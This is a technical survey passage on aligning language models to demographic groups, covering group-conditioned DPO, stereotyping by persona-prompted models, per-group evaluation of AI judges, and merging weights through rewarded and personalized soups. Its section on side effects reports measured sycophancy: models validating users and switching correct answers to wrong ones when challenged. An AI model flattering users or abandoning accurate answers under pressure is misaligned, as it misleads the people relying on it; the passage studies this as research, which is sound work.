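A model could improve on this measure by moving towards answers that are popular with everyone, so questions where the groups' most common answers differ are more informative. On these questions, the original models chose a given group's answer 29.1% of the time. After DPO, models chose the answer of the group they were aligned to 40.6% of the time and another group's answer 28.0% of the time. SFT raised both rates, to 37.7% and 30.3%, so part of its gain was not specific to the group. Under DPO, the difference between the two rates was largest for political leaning, at 26.8 percentage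 points, and smallest for marital status, at 7.2.

Every group gained from DPO, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on every axis. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Axis | Gap before | Gap after DPO | Best served after DPO | Difference in gains statistically resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 5.6 | 11.7 | Democrats | Yes |
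| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 | Women | Yes |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 | Never married | Yes, against married or partnered people |
| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 | Low income | No |
| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 | Some college | No |

Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. The groups on each axis had the same number of training pairs on the same questions, so the amount of data does not explain the differences. Republicans' answers may be further from the models' original outputs, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They also trained each adapter only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

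### Side effects on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. Training on what a group likes to hear might increase it, so Zhao and colleagues scored every model on seven measures of sycophancy. Three are ratings of the model's replies to 200 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The other four use factual questions, either with a hint about what the user believes or with a challenge to the model's answer.

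None of these inputs states the user's group. A model that could infer who was asking might adapt its reply to that person, which would look the same as a lasting change in its weights. The factual questions contain no demographic information, and a language model screened out posts that revealed the author's group. The SFT and DPO models also answered without a persona, although the prompted models kept theirs. The screening was imperfect, since human readers who checked 120 retained posts could infer gender in 18.3% of them, marital status in 18.3%, and political leaning in only one post.

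The next table averages the scores over all models and groups. Because the three methods start from the same four models, the difference between two methods' scores equals the difference between their average shifts. The last column shows how much of the variation in DPO's shifts the target group explains. The share expected if the group labels were shuffled is in brackets.

| Measure | Prompt | SFT | DPO | Explained by group |
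|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: affirming the author (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.52 | 2.80 | 43.9% (18.1%) |
| Indirectness: hedging (1–5) | 3.29 | 1.93 | 3.33 | 11.0% (8.0%) |
| Framing: accepting the author's account (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.64 | 4.41 | 2.5% (6.7%) |
| Average accuracy change across correct and misleading hints (points) | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 25.3% (21.5%) |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints (points) | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 14.8% (11.3%) |
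| Questions where a challenge turned a correct answer wrong | 13.0% | 13.7% | 12.2% | 27.4% (12.8%) |
| Net accuracy lost after a challenge (points; negative is a gain) | −5.1 | −9.1 | −6.2 | 32.0% (14.7%) |

Under DPO, only validation and the two challenge measures varied between groups by more than chance would explain. The clearest difference was between political groups. Validation fell in all four Republican-aligned models and rose in three of the four Democrat-aligned ones, which left the Democrat-aligned models 0.27 points higher on average. The gap was 0.26 points with prompts and 0.18 with SFT, although one SFT model reversed it. When challenged, the Democrat-aligned DPO models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican-aligned ones. Validation also rose slightly with the target group's education, from 2.72 for high school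 or less to 2.84 for college graduates.

SFT changed the models' style much more than DPO did. It reduced indirectness in all 52 of its models, by more than one point on the five-point scale, probably because the training replies had been selected for not hedging. Less hedging is not necessarily worse, but SFT models also did worse when given misleading hints. Those aligned to college graduates lost 12.0 points of accuracy and those aligned to people with a high-school education or less lost 2.7, though such contrasts are uncertain because each adapter was trained only once. DPO also matched the target group better than SFT in 83% of paired comparisons. The prompt shifted the seven measures about as much as DPO did but barely improved the match.

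Averaging the measures into one sycophancy score would hide much of the change, because the measures often move in opposite directions. Nine of the 52 DPO models would count as unchanged on this average, even though each had at least one measure that moved by more than a standard deviation.

The validation result may come from the models applying opinions learned in training to new cases, rather than from sycophancy. One post came from a man who left work for five hours when his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and whose supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democrat-aligned model defended him and blamed the employer, while its Republican-aligned counterpart stressed workplace policy. The most similar training item for both was a question about cutting work hours to balance work and family, on which the two groups' most common answers were opposite. Zhao and colleagues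 suggest that later work train control models on groups formed by dividing the respondents at random. If those models shifted just as much, the demographic label would not be the cause.

### Groups as proxies for their members

A more basic objection is that a group's most common answer misdescribes many of its members. The training pairs reject every other answer, including ones that a large minority chose. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) includes a baseline that predicts each person will give the most common answer among people with similar demographics. It was right 58.9% of the time on US social attitudes and 38.8% of the time on values questions from 63 countries. The US demographic profiles combined age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, which made them far more specific than any of the 13 groups.

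*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which several people judged whether the same text was offensive. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and two annotators from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two from different groups.

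Language models tend to exaggerate these weak links. Chen and colleagues gave four models people's demographic profiles and had them answer as those people. Among real respondents, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports a similar pattern on abortion and immigration, where models often gave a subgroup's majority answer with a much higher probability than its real members did. But some subgroups really are close to unanimous. In the survey data on abortion, more than 95% of members shared the same opinion in 40% of subgroups.

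The distortion can also differ between groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions as members of various groups and found systematic differences in how varied the descriptions were and how many words marked them as typical of a group.

All this evidence of stereotyping comes from prompting. Fine-tuning on real answers could in principle correct the stereotyping, but training only on the most common answer is unlikely to, because the data then contain no disagreement within the group.

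### Whether a pooled model does better

A defender of conditioning can reply that a pooled model also misdescribes these people. In the two-group example, the pooled reward favours the answer that most of group B rejects. Giving group B its own margin halves the group's average log loss, although its atypical members fare worse.

The reply depends on training that preserves the group's actual split. Suppose a developer labels every comparison from group B with the group's most common choice, as Zhao and colleagues did with survey answers. This relabels the 20% of judgements that favour a, so the training loss keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative. At a margin of −5, the average loss on group B's real judgements returns to 1.01, the same as under the pooled reward. At more negative margins, the group would be better off with the pooled reward, even though the conditional policy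 gives the group's most common answer almost every time. A test that counts only matches with the most common answer cannot detect this.

Experiments on real judgements partly support the reply. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict whether an annotator would find a text offensive, with and without the annotator's demographic profile. The profile did not improve predictions for individual annotators. Balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, was 58.3% without it and 58.0% or 56.5% with it, depending on whether the model also reasoned explicitly about the profile's effect. The profile did improve predictions of group averages, reducing the mean squared error from 0.198 to about 0.18.

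Their explanation is that individual quirks hide a small but real group effect. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance that demographics cannot explain, the expected squared error for the mean of $n$ annotators is

$$\text{error in the predicted mean} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The second term is large for one person and shrinks as more people are averaged, which is why researchers can miss the effect in individual predictions. But a chatbot answers one person at a time, and the demographic label is still a weak predictor for that person.

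The gain in the averages may not come entirely from group differences. The profile helped even more in predicting the average over all annotators, reducing the error from 0.120 to 0.095 or 0.075. It also improved the models' estimates of how a broad population would see a text, although those estimates should not depend on the annotator. One possible reason is that different profiles produce varied predictions, and averaging them reduces error even if the profiles carry little information. Shuffling the profiles between annotators would test this.

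The benefit also seems to depend on how much people disagree about the question. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models with personas generally predicted survey answers better when people's answers varied a lot than when they varied little. Models without personas showed the opposite pattern. A developer might therefore condition on the group for divisive questions and use a pooled policy for the rest.

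To decide between the two positions, a developer would need to train a pooled policy and a group-conditioned policy on the same individual judgements and test both on new people. The main measure should be each person's log loss, reported separately for people who disagree with their group's majority. A third policy, conditioned on a person's own earlier choices, would show whether group membership adds any information beyond those choices. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some studies credit demographics with an improvement over text alone but don't compare demographics with annotator identity alone. A fourth policy with shuffled group labels would reveal any gain unrelated to the groups. If conditioning lowered the average loss but raised it for atypical members, the developer would still have to decide how much weight those members' losses deserve.

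### Testing group by group

A pooled evaluation can miss a failure that affects one group, whichever policy a developer chooses. *AltRA-Test* demonstrates this for language models used as judges. The test draws three human ratings of an item, replaces one with the model's rating and repeats this across many items. A model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

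Of the four judges that passed when tested on the whole pool of 123 annotators, only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only in the Latinx group, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. The Latinx group had 22 annotators, so the two humans left on a pooled panel were both Latinx only about 3% of the time, and a judge could consistently disagree with the group with little effect on the pooled result. Latinx annotators agreed with one another more than the members of any other group did, which suggests they had a shared view that the judges could miss.

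In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed the pooled test. When the larger group dominated the pool, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it predicted that group's views more accurately than the human annotators did. However, the failures on real data were all narrow, and a judge given 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. The Latinx result therefore needs repeating with more annotators.

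Evaluations of group-aligned models have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to score validation, indirectness and framing, and compared its scores with those of three graduate students and an existing set of human labels. This comparison indicates whether the judge applies the scoring rules as people do in general, but not whether members of each target group would rate the replies the same way. Checking that requires at least three ratings per item from every group, and about 100 items are often enough. For five groups, this comes to 1,500 human ratings.

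## Rewarded soups: interpolating the weights of separately trained models

Training a separate adapter for each group provides no intermediate model for a user who wants a compromise. Rewarded soups create such models by averaging the weights of already trained experts. Rame and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using experts trained on rewards for qualities such as the completeness or factual accuracy of a summary. Developers can average the weights of experts trained on different preference groups' rewards in the same way.

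### The procedure

The method has three steps:

1. Developers take one pre-trained model and fine-tune a separate copy on each of the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$. This produces expert weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. The runs do not communicate, so they can happen at the same time or in different places.
2. Developers form soups $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where the mixing weights $\lambda_i$ are at least zero and sum to one. They draw many sets of mixing weights at random, score each soup's responses to validation prompts with the user's reward, and keep the best set. If they already know the user's preference weights $\mu$, they can skip the search and set $\lambda = \mu$.
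3. They load the chosen average as a single network. It costs no more to run than one expert.

Scalarisation mixes the rewards before training, whereas a soup mixes the weights afterwards.

The name "rewarded soups" comes from model soups, an earlier technique that averages models trained on the same objective with different settings, mainly to reduce random variation. On image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two models trained on the same reward covered only a small part of the trade-off between rewards, so covering more of it requires models trained on different rewards.

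### Two working hypotheses

Nothing guarantees that averaged weights will give a working model, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Rame and colleagues therefore state two working hypotheses and test them experimentally. The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$ and every set of mixing weights,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\geq\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

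where $R_k(\theta)$ is the average score of the model with weights $\theta$. If one expert scores 10 on a reward and another scores 4, the model halfway between them must score at least 7.

The second hypothesis is that the soups cover the Pareto front, so that for every point on the front some soup has the same scores. This hypothesis implies a lemma that, for any user whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, $\sum_i \mu_i R_i$, some soup is optimal. The proof is that a model that maximises the weighted sum must lie on the front, since a model that beat it on every reward would have a larger sum. By the hypothesis, some soup matches its scores and so also maximises the sum.

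The lemma shows only that suitable mixing weights exist, and they need not equal $\mu$. It also does not cover users whose reward is not a weighted sum, such as someone who values a helpful answer only if it is accurate.

Researchers do not know the true front of a language model, so they cannot check the second hypothesis directly. Rame and colleagues instead compare soups with models retrained on weighted sums of the rewards, keeping the starting model, data and algorithm the same. A soup that matches a retrained model does as well as the method that needs more compute, but both may fall short of the front.

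### A case where only the first hypothesis holds

Linear mode connectivity compares a soup only with its own experts, so it can hold even when better models lie off the line between them. Consider a model with just two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$R_1 = -(x^2 + 4y^2), \qquad R_2 = -\big(4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\big)$$

| Model | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First expert, (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
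| Second expert, (1, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Average of the experts' scores | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Soup at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Model off the line, (0.8, 0.2) | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Every soup has the form $(t, t)$, with scores of $-5t^2$ and $-5(1-t)^2$. These never fall below the interpolated scores of $-5t$ and $-5(1-t)$, so the first hypothesis holds along the whole line. The second hypothesis fails because (0.8, 0.2) scores higher than the midpoint on both rewards. For every soup except the two experts, some point off the line scores higher on both rewards.

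The soups fail here because the two rewards are sensitive to different weights. An error in $y$ lowers $R_1$ four times as much as an equal error in $x$, and the reverse holds for $R_2$. The best compromise moves $x$ 80% of the way to the second expert and $y$ only 20% of the way, but a soup has to use the same mixing weight $\lambda$ for both. Searching over $\lambda$ would not help, since 0.5 is already the best value for a user who cares equally about the two rewards.

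Rame and colleagues prove a bound on this loss for two quadratic rewards that curve along the same axes. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any axis, and suppose that each expert beats the other by $\Delta$ on its own reward. For a user with preference weights $1-\mu$ and $\mu$, the best soup falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta$$

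With $M = 4$, $\Delta = 5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the bound is 0.45, which is exactly the gap between −1.25 and −0.80. The example is therefore the worst case for its value of $M$. If the curvatures are equal, $M$ is 1 and soups lose nothing. For a user with equal preference weights, the largest possible loss is 2.8% of $\Delta$ at $M = 2$, 9% at $M = 4$ and 16.7% at $M = 10$, and it approaches 25% as $M$ grows. A quadratic approximates a real reward reasonably well only while the experts' weights stay close together, and estimating $M$ for a model with billions of weights is impractical. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting it.

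Even when some soup is optimal, its mixing weights may differ from the user's preference weights. Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, with $R_1 = -\theta^2$ and $R_2 = -4(\theta-1)^2$. A user who values both rewards equally gets an average score of −0.625 from an even soup of the two experts, but −0.40 from a soup that gives the second expert a share of 0.8. When each reward curves equally in all directions, an expert's best share is proportional to its preference weight times the curvature of its reward. This may partly explain the loss that Kong and colleagues found when they set $\lambda$ equal to $\mu$.

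### What a soup of language models averages

The closed-form solution for RLHF gives some reason to expect weight averaging to work better for language models than in the two-weight example. Under that solution, an expert trained on reward $R_i$ has the reference policy's log-probabilities plus $\frac{1}{\beta} R_i(x,y)$ and a constant for each prompt. If fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the log-probabilities change linearly with them, averaging the experts' weights also averages their log-probabilities. The soup's log-probability is then $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i R_i(x,y)$, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the exact solution for the reward $\sum_i \lambda_i R_i$, so in this idealised case the soup is identical to a model retrained on the weighted sum, and $\lambda = \mu$ is the right choice.

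In the two-group example, a soup that mixes the two groups' experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has the average margin of 1.12, compared with the pooled margin of 0.80. A soup can therefore reflect how strongly each group feels, but the developer needs group labels to train the experts.

A soup also behaves differently from a random choice between the experts. On the earlier question about how cars get stolen, with $\beta = 0.1$, the helpfulness expert almost always answers and the harmlessness expert almost always refuses, so picking one at random would produce an answer half the time. Averaging their log-probabilities produces an answer 0.7% of the time, because the harmlessness expert's margin is larger. But the linear approximation may no longer hold for two experts this far apart.

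Rame and colleagues prove a related result for a network's predictions in general. As the experts' weights get closer together, the difference between the soup's predictions and the average of the experts' predictions shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights. On captioning, averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the weights, but it doubles the computation needed to run the model.

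### Tests on language models

In the original language experiments, Rame and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, to follow instructions. They then trained one low-rank adapter per reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy.

On two summarisation tasks, they also retrained the model on a series of weighted sums of the rewards to compare complete fronts. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, which they call hypervolume. Unlike in the Panacea experiments, a lower hypervolume is better here.

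| Task | Rewarded soups | Retraining on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

The soups' area was 8% larger on news and about 1% smaller on Reddit, so neither method was consistently better. For answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a general assistant, Rame and colleagues retrained a model only on the equal-weight average of the two rewards, and the soups' front passed through that model's scores. On every task, the soups scored above the straight line between the two experts, as linear mode connectivity requires. Doubling the length of training on the news task did not change this.

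These results are weaker evidence about conflict between groups of people. Outside summarisation, the reward models all scored answers on whether they were adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training, so their scores probably agreed much more than those of two opposed groups would. The responses were also only 16 to 32 tokens long.

One set of summaries suggests that an intermediate model can make a factual error that neither expert makes. The models summarized a news story about mobs in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness expert mentioned the killings and the no-go zones that followed, while the accuracy expert wrote only that the violence had caused panic and death. Four of the nine soups interpolated between these experts wrote that the mobs had arrested suspected vampires, which is in neither expert's summary. All the summaries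 were grammatical, and general measures of text quality changed smoothly from one expert to the other, so those measures would not catch this kind of error.

### Image generation and conflicting rewards

Experiments on image generation show more clearly what happens when rewards conflict. Rame and colleagues used a model with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models of aesthetic taste, one trained on 250,000 rated photographs and the other on 3,500 real-life and manga images. They generated 10,000 images. For each reward, they kept the half that scored best and fine-tuned about 10% of the model's weights on it.

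The soups did better than retraining on the weighted sums. Soups with a 10% or 20% share of the manga expert even outscored the photograph expert on the photograph reward. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging sometimes beats retraining because it also smooths out random variation between training runs, which is why researchers first made model soups.

They then added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images. It conflicted with the other two because the safety detector flagged low-quality images less often. This time, retraining on all three rewards together gave higher scores than the soup. Similarly, in captioning, soups did well when the two rewards were similar measures of overlap with human captions, but retraining did better when one of them was METEOR, whose expert did worse on all the other measures. Opposed rewards probably push the experts further apart and raise $M$, and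 both effects weaken the case for averaging.

The captioning experiments also gave direct evidence that interpolating between two experts is not strictly Pareto-optimal. Rame and colleagues trained another model on the equal-weight sum of the two rewards and interpolated between it and each expert. This produced a better front than interpolating between the two experts alone. A developer who can do an extra training run could therefore use it to train a compromise model. Bone Soup, a later merging method, trains the models it merges on mixtures of rewards.

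### Why the experts need a shared pre-trained start

Two networks can compute the same function with their weights in a different order. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $\max(x, 0) + \max(-x, 0)$, using input weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units makes the weights −1 and 1 without changing the output. Averaging the weights of the two versions sets both input weights to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $x$. Large networks trained from different random starts can have mismatches like this throughout.

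*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) measures how much accuracy is lost when the weights of small networks are interpolated. For pairs of networks that each recognise handwritten digits with about 97% accuracy, accuracy dropped by about 25 percentage points at the worst point on the line between their weights. Matching up the corresponding units before interpolating reduced the drop to about 2 points.

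Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained model mostly avoids the problem, because the units already have their roles and a short run changes them little. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of the same language model on mathematics, instructions, code or general text. Interpolating between two copies moved smoothly from one skill to the other without a notable loss in either. The interpolated models were better when the shared model had been pre-trained on more text. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) describes the known cases of linear mode connectivity as few. It lists fine-tuning runs that differ in their random order, settings, datasets or rewards, all starting from a shared model.

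However, a shared starting model is not always enough for interpolation to work. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolates between adapters that different training methods produced from one base model, and measures the log loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems. The loss changed steadily between some pairs of methods, but between DPO and a method called RIFT it rose steeply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64, which the paper interprets as a barrier. The measure is biased against models trained with DPO because they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but the paper concludes that interpolation fails even after allowing for length. The experts in a soup should therefore probably share a training method as well as a starting model.

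### Two control experiments with opposite results

Rame and colleagues also tested soups on a simulated humanoid that learns to run. The reward is its speed minus $\alpha$ times a penalty for forceful movements. They trained one policy with $\alpha = 0.1$, then fine-tuned a risky copy with $\alpha = 0$ and a cautious copy with $\alpha = 1$. The soups scored above the line between the two experts in every training setting tested. A policy retrained with $\alpha = 0.5$ did slightly better than the soups, so this task supports the first hypothesis more clearly than the second.

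*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) reported the opposite result. LEMUR trains a set of control policies on the preferences of several teachers, and Adikari and colleagues wanted to rule out interpolation as an alternative that needs less compute. They tested it on a simulated cheetah with two scripted teachers. Teacher A weighted the two parts of the true reward 0.6 and 0.4, and teacher B did the reverse. They trained one policy on each teacher's learned reward model, starting both from the same initial weights, and then averaged all the weights of the two policies.

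| Mixing weight on B's policy | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

In the table, both teachers' returns fall by about two-thirds between a mixing weight of 0.2 and the midpoint, then recover on the other side. The table omits the two original policies, so it does not strictly show that linear mode connectivity fails. But the first hypothesis could hold only if the original policies scored, on average, no better than the midpoint, which is hard to believe.

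The teachers' returns rise and fall together, so conflict between them does not explain the collapse. Because Teacher A prefers speed, the first part of the reward is presumably forward speed and the second a penalty for effort. The averaged policy has mostly lost the ability to run. Solving for the two parts gives a speed component that falls from about 4,030 at a mixing weight of 0.2 to 1,460 at the midpoint, while the effort component only moves from −208 to −146.

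The settings of the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Humanoid (2023) | Cheetah (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start | A policy that had trained for 500 million steps on a similar reward | The same initial weights |
| Algorithm | PPO | Soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past experience |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.0003 in LEMUR's main cheetah runs |
| Rewards | Two formulas that differ only in $\alpha$ | Two models learned separately from comparisons |

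The shared start is the most likely explanation. The humanoid could already run before the two copies separated, and fine-tuning only had to adjust its style. Adikari and colleagues specify a common initialisation for the cheetah policies but no common training on the task. LEMUR's usual pre-training lasts 100,000 steps and rewards exploration but not running, so even policies that started from those same pre-trained weights would have had to learn to run separately, and could have found incompatible ways to do it. Rame and colleagues had already warned that linear mode connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch, and Adikari and colleagues explain their result similarly.

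The higher learning rate may also have moved the policies further apart, but the experiment changed too many things at once to separate the causes. A better test would be to train one cheetah policy to run, fine-tune it with SAC on each teacher's reward, and report the returns of both experts and the soups. Interpolation does seem able to work on control tasks, since *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports interpolated motion-generation models that score strictly above the line between their fine-tuned experts.

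The cheetah result is therefore a limited warning for language models, which nearly always start from extensive pre-training. It would apply more directly if each expert had to learn a substantial new skill during fine-tuning.

### Merging low-rank adapters

Soups of language models usually combine low-rank adapters, and there is a wrong way to average these that looks natural. An adapter stores two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the update to a large weight matrix, $\Delta W = BA$ (leaving out a constant scale). A correct soup of two experts averages the updates:

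$$\Delta W_{\text{soup}} = \lambda B_1 A_1 + (1-\lambda) B_2 A_2$$

Averaging the factors first and then multiplying them gives a different result, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) sets out:

$$\lambda^2 B_1 A_1 + (1-\lambda)^2 B_2 A_2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\,(B_1 A_2 + B_2 A_1)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, each expert's own update has a quarter of its trained strength instead of half. The other half of the total weight goes to cross terms that combine one expert's $A$ with the other's $B$. These combinations were not tested in either training run.

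Averaging the factors separately can erase the update entirely. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are single numbers, the first expert has $B_1 = A_1 = 1$ and the second has $B_2 = A_2 = -1$. Each expert's update is the product of its factors, which is 1, so the average of the updates is also 1. But the averaged factors are both zero, so the merged adapter does nothing. Larger adapters have the same problem because many different pairs of factors give the same product. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) addresses this by rotating each adapter's factors into a common orientation before averaging them.

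Subtracting one formula from the other shows how large the error is:

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)$$

The error disappears if the experts share either factor. Experts that continue training from the same adapter start with no error, and the error stays small while at least one of the factors remains similar across experts. Starting the adapters from different random values does not limit the error in this way.

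The loss of strength grows with the number of experts. With $N$ equally weighted adapters, averaging the factors leaves each expert's own update at $1/N^2$ of its trained size, whereas averaging the updates leaves it at $1/N$. For eight adapters, this is 1/64 instead of 1/8. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports that its first runs averaged the factors by mistake. In the experiments of *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately typically lowered performance by more than 10% compared with merging their products.

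Developers can avoid the error in several ways. They can add the averaged update directly to the base model's weights, which gives an ordinary network with no adapter. If they want to keep an adapter, they can stack the experts' $A$ matrices and place their weighted $B$ matrices side by side. This reproduces the weighted sum exactly, but the adapter grows with each expert. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) uses this method. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to average the updates and then use the best approximation of the result that fits the original adapter size.

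In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built soups from 16 to 29 experts. They estimated each user's preference weights from that user's choices between pairs of outputs, then used the estimates directly as mixing weights. They argue that this gives the user the best soup, on the explicit assumption that the right mixing weights $\lambda$ equal the user's true preference weights $\mu$. The examples above show that this assumption can fail. After 100 choices per simulated user, the personalised soups beat an equal mixture in 91.7% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories.

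Shen and colleagues merged their adapters by averaging the factors, so the strength of each expert's own update scales with the square of its share in the mixture. In an equal mixture of 29 radiology experts, each expert's own update has 1/841 of its trained strength. A personalised soup gives some experts a larger share, so part of its advantage over the equal mixture may come from a stronger update rather than a better match to the user. The mixing weights did carry some personal information, since in six pairs of simulated users, each user preferred the soup fitted to their own choices over the one fitted to the other's.

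## Personalized soups and later ways of merging

Shen and colleagues inferred each user's mixing weights from that user's choices. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed, in *Personalized Soups*, that users declare their preferences and developers average the parameters of one expert policy per declared preference. The merging step comes from rewarded soups, whose original language experiments mostly used reward models that scored similar qualities. Jang and colleagues instead trained experts on preferences that openly conflict.

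### Six preferences, eight combinations

The preferences form three pairs of opposites:

| Dimension | One preference | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil could easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and funny | Unfriendly |

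A simulated user picks one preference from each row, which gives eight possible combinations. The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. For each of 10,000 prompts, the larger Tulu-30B wrote pairs of responses with a preference stated in its prompt. GPT-4, used in place of human annotators, picked the response that fitted the preference better. Reward models trained on these pairs alone were less robust during reinforcement learning, so the researchers added comparisons with a neutral response and a negative one. They then trained one low-rank adapter per preference with PPO.

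For each user, the developer averages the three experts that match the user's choices. Six experts cover all eight combinations, and the number of training runs grows with the number of preferences rather than the number of combinations.

The alternative method, Prompted-MORL (for multi-objective reinforcement learning), trains a single policy. Each training prompt ends with three stated preferences, one per dimension. A reward model scores the policy's response three times, once against each preference, and PPO maximises the average of the three scores. Training covers all eight combinations of preferences.

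Under the linear approximation from the previous section, the two methods have the same target, the policy that is optimal for the average of the three rewards. Comparing them therefore tests which method gets closer to that policy in practice.

Although the list contains opposites, no soup in these experiments merges an expert with its opposite. The merged preferences can conflict, as when someone wants a concise answer at PhD level, but they are largely compatible. The experiments are therefore better evidence about combining one person's wishes than about compromising between opposed groups.

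### A disagreement between judges

Jang and colleagues tested the methods on 50 open-ended prompts. A judge compared two methods' responses on one dimension at a time, and the response that won more dimensions won the comparison. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers made 240. The table shows each method's win rate, excluding ties and averaging over its five opponents. The last column gives the human averages recalculated from the paper's counts of wins and losses, because several of its published human win rates do not match those counts.

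| Method | GPT-4 | People, as published | People, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.0% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% | 42.6% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% | 47.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | 53.0% | 52.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% | 57.2% |
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-4 slightly favoured soups over Prompted-MORL, while people slightly favoured Prompted-MORL. In direct comparisons, soups won 174 and lost 154 according to GPT-4, and won 67 and lost 86 according to people. If the methods were equally good, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 30% and 15% of the time, respectively, and probably more often, since the same prompts recur in every combination.

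The recalculated averages also put supervised fine-tuning slightly ahead of Prompted-MORL. Supervised fine-tuning was the simplest of the trained methods and only imitated the responses GPT-4 had picked for each single preference. It still lost narrowly to soups in direct comparisons with both judges. The results support training on individual preferences over ordinary RLHF when the user has stated preferences, but they don't reliably rank the three ways of doing so.

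Jang and colleagues used the 50 test prompts to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep, so the scores of the policies trained with reinforcement learning are probably somewhat too high. The base model had no checkpoints to choose from, so its score doesn't have this bias. Soups may have gained more from this selection than Prompted-MORL, because they involve six policies instead of one.

GPT-4 also judged which responses were better in general, with no preference stated. Ordinary RLHF did best, as expected, since it was trained on that criterion. The soups, Prompted-MORL and supervised fine-tuning performed about as well as the base model, and prompting without training did clearly worse. On this evidence, users who state no preferences should get the ordinary RLHF model.

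In a final experiment, the researchers added sassy and sarcastic styles, bringing the number of combinations to 16. They trained two new experts for the soups and retrained Prompted-MORL on everything. With GPT-4 as the only judge, soups won 59% of the decided comparisons. However, the sample answers did not always fit the requested style. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, two soups were both meant to give simple, sarcastic answers, but the one meant to be concise produced 54 words and the one meant to be informative produced 23.

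### From declared preferences to groups of people

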